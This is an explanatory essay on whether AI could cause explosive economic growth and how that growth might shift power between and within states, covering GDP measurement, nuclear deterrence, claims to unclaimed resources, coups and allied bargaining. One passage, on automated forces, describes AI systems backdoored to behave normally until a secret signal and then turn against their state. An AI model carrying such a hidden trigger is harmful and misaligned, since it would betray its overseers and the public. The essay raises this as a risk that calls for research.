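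The argument is persuasive for services that people buy for the result, but weaker for services they value because a person provides them. People still watch other people play chess, though programs have been better than any person for many years. Jones likewise expects that people may choose to value art, music and sport that involve other people.

The point about hours also depends on fairly equal incomes. If a small group owned most of the machines, its members could hire many people without giving up any of their own time. Even with equal incomes, people who could live comfortably on the income from their share of the machines might work only for very high pay. Human services could then account for a large share of spending but few hours of work.

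That share would affect measured growth, because real GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth in different goods and services, weighted by spending on each. Suppose everything machines make doubles every 26 months, as in Binder's slower case, while the quantity and quality of human services stay the same. If human services made up 10% of GDP, measured growth would be about 33% a year. At 18% of GDP it would be 30%, and at half of GDP only 17%.

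### When output explodes but GDP does not

The same weighting explains why the enormous growth in computing power has had so little effect on GDP. Its price collapsed as it became plentiful, so each further increase counted for less in GDP. Philip Trammell, who wrote the review of growth theory with Korinek, points out more generally that real GDP is not a physical quantity. Machines could multiply the production of steel, energy and robots many times over while measured GDP grew modestly, if people came to spend most of their money on things that stayed scarce.

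Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by the output figures that statistical agencies publish, provided the agencies properly account for new products. Shulman mostly argues about physical capacity, such as how many robots an energy supply could run. He could be right about the robots even if published output never reached Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold. Some of the forecasters who expected unusually high growth told the Forecasting Research Institute that US GDP might stop being a useful measure, since it is unclear whether it would include production in space.

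### Why growth is not already rising

Wiblin asked why growth in rich countries has been flat or falling for 50 years if AGI might transform the economy within a decade or two. Economists often make this point over a longer period. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of a journal article by Jones, notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without raising the long-run rate.

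Shulman answers that computers have so far done only a small part of the work people do. They replaced the clerks who did arithmetic by hand and went on to do billions of times more of it, but the extra arithmetic was worth little because other work did not keep pace. Doubling a country's population, by contrast, adds every kind of work at once. He estimates that each doubling of computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in computing power multiplies revenue by about four. As AI learns to replace workers more broadly, he expects each doubling of computing power to at least double revenue.

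He adds that total computing power was small until recently. If an H100 chip matches one brain, adding 10 million chips in a year to a world of 8 billion people raises the number of brain equivalents by about 0.1%.

Erdil and Besiroglu give another reason why past inventions did not speed up growth. In the theory they favour, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers and workers can rise, which for people is a few per cent a year at most. Electricity made workers more productive but did not provide a way to build more of them. The theory also fits a much earlier period, when better technology fed more people, the larger population produced more ideas, and growth slowly accelerated. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that other explanations of economic history, such as those based on institutions, would make explosive growth less certain.

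Recent data show no clear break from past growth. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the long-run growth of income per person. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports official figures showing a faster annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter alone, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, and quarterly figures are volatile.

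This is evidence against the idea that the whole economy already behaves like the computer industry, since Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation begins with growth of 4.2%. But it provides almost no evidence about the longer run, because in their slow simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything and one that never will follow almost the same path for 75 years. The share of income going to computing, or the revenue gained from each doubling of computing power, might be an earlier sign of the change Shulman expects.

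### Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu examined three arguments for explosive growth and nine against, and judged how likely each was to settle the question. One of their main complaints was that sceptics rarely put numbers on their objections. Several of the objections pointed to a real obstacle, such as scarce land or a preference for human-made goods, without showing that it would keep growth below 30%. Jones and Tonetti's later simulations supply numbers for one of these objections, but only for automation at roughly the speeds already seen.

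Erdil and Besiroglu took regulation more seriously. They thought it could prevent explosive growth, but probably only if governments worldwide kept it up for a long time, even as the cost of training AI fell. They were also unsure how fast automation would spread and how valuable superhuman abilities would be.

Erdil and Besiroglu agree most closely with Shulman on production, although their model does not need the intelligence explosion that he expects to come first. They give even odds of explosive growth, but over the period to 2100, which is much longer than his 20 years. An earlier analysis by Davidson, which they cite, put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% even if sufficiently advanced AI arrived. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against much confidence in their own figure, because they reached it by applying growth models to conditions that no economy has experienced.

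## What rapid growth would do to power between and within states

Shulman cares about growth rates largely because of what they would do to power. If industry can double in months, a small lead in AI could become an enormous lead in factories and weapons before other countries can respond. He told 80,000 Hours that one state might then come to dominate the rest, either by using vastly more and better equipment to disarm them or by leaving them alone and outgrowing them.

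### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Shulman thinks a large enough industrial lead could remove that ability. A state with thousands of times more equipment could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and could send out huge numbers of small autonomous machines to disable weapons before launch. A rival one or two years behind might lose its arsenal with few deaths on either side. Wiblin added that an attacker would also have fewer moral qualms about a bloodless attack.

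Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence would probably survive. An attacker would have to disable almost every weapon at once, with no chance to rehearse against the real target, because a few surviving warheads could destroy its cities. The defender can hide its weapons, use decoys and protect its communications, often without the most advanced technology. Some countries have also prepared to retaliate even if their leaders are killed. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's orders for that situation.

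They also doubt that technical superiority brings political control. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, and it later lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan against far weaker opponents. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but little ability to force concessions on anything North Korea's leaders care about deeply.

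The North Korean case is good evidence that wealth alone does not overcome nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence against Shulman, because neither country has turned a thousandfold advantage into equipment for disarming North Korea. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also assume that rivals have time to adapt, and accept that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion. Pimpale (2026) starts from that possibility in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* and makes the opposing case that a large enough lead in AI might let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation.

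Winter-Levy pointed out that rivals would see an industrial build-up and could respond to it, whereas they might not notice a sudden improvement in how a state analyses intelligence. This makes Shulman's industrial route easier to counter, but frightened states might respond in dangerous ways, such as building more warheads or letting junior officers launch them. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states are more likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are less confident in their second strike. Fear of being disarmed could therefore raise the risk of war long before any country could disarm another.

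### Taking what nobody owns

The second route is to claim natural resources before rivals do, without attacking them. Once natural resources limit growth, power depends on who controls them, and most are unclaimed. Much of the sunlight that reaches Earth falls on international waters, and no state owns the Moon or the asteroids. Shulman imagines a country sending out machines that copy themselves until they occupy most of what is available. Rivals might have the same technology a year later but find little left to use, so the country would keep its lead even after they caught up technologically.

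Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating any part of space, including "by means of use or occupation", so a state that covered the Moon with robots would gain no legal title to it. Shulman described the treaty as making space the common heritage of all mankind, but that phrase comes from the Moon Agreement of 1979, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined. Article I of the 1967 treaty calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind".

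But the treaty has no explicit rule about who owns extracted materials, and since 2015 US law has let American citizens own what they mine in space. A country can also leave the treaty on one year's notice. Space law is therefore a clearer obstacle to claiming territory than Shulman suggested, but a much less clear obstacle to using it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids claims of sovereignty over international waters and treats deep-seabed minerals as a common heritage, but the United States has not ratified it.

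### What a head start is worth

Shulman's example is a country whose robots double 12 times in a year. If a rival starts a year later, the leader already has 2^12, or 4,096, times as many. In general, for two countries that start at the same size and grow at the same rate,

size ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

The table applies this to three leads. Anton Leicht, another Carnegie fellow, says in 80,000 Hours' *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026) that fast followers now trail the best American AI models by roughly the shortest of the three. A lead in AI need not become an equally long lead in robots.

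| Doubling time | Four-month lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 16 times | 4,096 times | 17 million times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |

If economies double every one to two years, as Binder's calculations support, a one-year lead makes the leader's economy at most twice the size of its rival's, so it would not produce thousands of interceptors per missile. The United States already has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's, as Winter-Levy noted, and Russia still deters it.

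The same ratio would determine how unclaimed resources are divided. If both countries expand until nothing is left, and each takes resources in proportion to its size, a leader that is R times larger ends up with R/(1 + R) of the total. With a one-year lead, that is 99.98% if economies double monthly and two thirds if they double yearly. The advantage could be permanent in both cases, but in the second the leader would still face a rival half its size.

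A twofold lead in GDP might matter more than it sounds if it also speeds up research. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss how twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Growth might also accelerate after the leader starts, and a fixed lead in time would then give a larger advantage each year.

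### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson examines accelerating growth in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He uses a model in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If one economy starts twice as large as another, then by the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 1.8-fold, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed at 2.

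The model treats each country as self-contained. Countries that trade grow more like a single economy, so a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson calculates that a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would raise its share to about 70%, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would be costly, since no country makes everything it needs, but a leader might accept a brief loss for lasting dominance.

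Davidson finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. If their systems directed workers in German factories, for example, the new robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that American companies badly wanted to make. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. He thinks the most likely version is a group of allies outgrowing authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on AI chips.

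One reader disputed this in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. The reader argued that once AI systems did all the sensitive research, no human employees would know the secrets, so spies could not steal them by getting hired. They also thought even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, provided others did not attack it or cut off its trade. Keeping secrets this way is plausible for research, but less so for robots, which a buyer can take apart.

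Davidson also considers a single company with $1 trillion of physical capital that doubles every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than his estimate of about $400 trillion for the rest of the world. If the capital doubled once a year, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He first thought monthly doubling so soon after AGI was unlikely, then added that rapid software progress beforehand made it more plausible.

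Davidson is unsure whether the first country to reach space could claim a share of its resources far larger than the country's share of world output. If it could not, claiming those resources would preserve an existing lead without enlarging it. He concludes, in line with the arithmetic above, that resources can make dominance permanent only after something else has created it.

### Would countries choose to go slower?

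Wiblin suggested that societies might refuse all this, since people already resist new housing and power stations and would have more to lose from upheaval as they grew richer. Shulman replied that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, the usual examples of technologies held back by regulation, offered much smaller rewards. France built many reactors and got cheap electricity, but could not supply the whole world, and no country became militarily helpless for lack of civilian reactors. He considered nuclear weapons a closer comparison, since every major power either built them or joined an alliance that had them.

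Shulman expects some governments to welcome robots. The United Arab Emirates might allow construction that raised its income a hundredfold while the United States did not, and American voters would notice. Binder makes the same argument about neighbouring US states, and thinks even a joint ban by the United States and China would fail unless they could stop every other country too.

Slower growth would weaken the pressure on countries that wait. If economies doubled every year, a country that held back for a year would end up half the size of a rival that did not. That would still alarm any great power, but it would leave time to negotiate or change course.

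Shulman accepts that the great powers might agree to slow growth. Even an enthusiast for growth, he said, might prefer an economy that doubled every year to one that doubled every month. At full speed, a four- or five-year term of office could be like electing a British prime minister in 1800 and keeping them until today. But each country would have to trust that the others were slowing down too. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a slowdown in frontier AI would hurt the United States more than China, because American strategy is a bet on AGI while China is catching up in chipmaking. An agreement would therefore have to compensate the United States, and he thinks China is even less likely to offer that than the United States is to agree to pause.

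### Why Shulman would save a pause for later

In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he did not support it, although he agreed with a later statement that AI could cause human extinction. His main reason was that a pause would achieve more later. A six-month pause delays half a doubling if AI capabilities double once a year, but six doublings if AI is automating its own research and capabilities double every month. By then, the systems would also be far more dangerous and the public would have clearer evidence of the danger.

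He also worried that if only the most cautious companies paused, the least cautious would gain influence, and the race might be closer when safety mattered most. He would prefer a binding agreement among the great powers or, failing that, a leader far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety without being overtaken. Neither is possible at short notice, because governments would need ways to track AI chips and check compliance, which he thinks they must start building years in advance.

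### Rulers who no longer need their citizens

Automation would also change the balance of power inside countries. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped keep governments accountable. He warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate." If machines generated the revenue and did the fighting, rulers could ignore the public, as some governments funded by oil already do.

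Shulman is optimistic about democracies. Many governments already redistribute a large share of national output, and in some places public spending is half of GDP. If output rose a hundredfold and that share stayed the same, people who could no longer earn a wage would still be far richer than today. Shulman expects the share to rise. High taxes on wages and investment discourage work and saving, but a government can auction the right to use land or sunlight without reducing the supply of either. He thinks voters would demand a share of resource income if a typical person could earn $500,000 a year from work but receive $100 million from that share.

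If world output rose a hundredfold, sharing just 1% of it equally would give everyone today's average output per person, but rulers would have to choose to share it. Shulman fears that dictators who did not need their people could take their property, or torture and kill them, with little to restrain them. He contrasts Norway and Alaska, which have spread their oil income widely, with countries where a small elite steals the oil money. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that it matters a great deal who holds power when the new wealth arrives.

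Foreign pressure might help, and so might emigration, though emigrants would need a country willing to take them. Shulman thinks even a brutal government might let people leave, since it would no longer need their labour and other countries could easily afford to support them.

### Making automated forces refuse a coup

A democracy can also become a dictatorship. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that democracies usually avoid coups because election losers expect decent treatment and another chance to win, and because soldiers may refuse to help overthrow the government. Robot soldiers that obeyed every order would remove the second protection. If they all answered to one general or president, that person could take control without persuading anyone else.

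He therefore wants AI systems in the army and police to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers are supposed to. They would also have to resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, or a plotter could first reprogram them to obey. Deciding what counts as illegal is the hard part. In several Latin American crises, the president and congress each claimed to be in the right, the courts were divided, and the army decided which side prevailed. Automated forces would need rules for such disputes in advance.

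Shulman wants those rules to need approval from a large majority that includes opposition parties, so that no government could write them for its own benefit. He compares this to the US Federal Election Commission, which has members from both main parties. He also suggests letting courts act immediately on violations, and perhaps holding elections more often. He admits that these changes would meet great resistance, and Wiblin notes that changing the US election schedule would probably require a constitutional amendment.

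All of this depends on knowing what an AI system will do in a crisis. Its developers could train it to behave normally until it received a secret signal, then change sides. Shulman doubts that inspectors could reliably find such a backdoor today, since even intelligence agencies cannot find every flaw in Windows. Rival parties could build the system together and check everything that went into it, but people have hidden flaws in openly published software too. Shulman wants governments to fund research on this now, partly because a contractor could otherwise use a secret password to turn an army against its own state.

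Davidson's essay for Forethought links coups to world domination. A democracy would struggle to stop its companies from selling technology abroad, and many of its citizens would object to shutting out friendly countries. A small group that seized power and governed with obedient AI systems could block those sales much more easily, so a coup in the leading country would remove one of the main obstacles to outgrowing the rest of the world.

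### What allies can ask for

Shulman uses the Netherlands to show what is at stake for smaller countries. The leading AI models depend on ASML's chipmaking machines, but American companies build the models. He thinks Dutch politicians should seek guarantees, perhaps by treaty, that the United States will share the benefits and not seize unclaimed resources or interfere in Dutch elections. To check that the United States was keeping these promises, the Netherlands would need its own AI expertise and inspectors in American data centres.

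Wiblin asked what would stop the United States from switching to a different model once it no longer needed Dutch help. Shulman had no complete answer, but he suggested that several countries could build a system jointly, or that each could train its own copy from a shared recipe. AI systems as capable as people might also report an attempt to steal or reprogram them.

Leicht, speaking two years later, puts much less trust in promises from Washington. By then the US government had briefly used export controls to restrict a model from the American AI company Anthropic, days after the company released it. He told 80,000 Hours that allied countries should make deals with American AI companies instead, offering data centres in exchange for the same access that American customers get. If Washington tried to cut the allies off, the companies would lobby to protect their investments. He also wants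 allied governments to stop foreign buyers from acquiring their key suppliers, and to modernise their factories so that the United States has less reason to replace them.

His fallback is for allied democracies to build a leading AI model themselves, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. They would need around 3 million advanced American chips, and to get those chips they might have to threaten to withhold ASML's machines. Leicht doubts this will happen and expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. He and Shulman both think smaller countries should bargain now, because their leverage will shrink if the United States learns to make what they supply.
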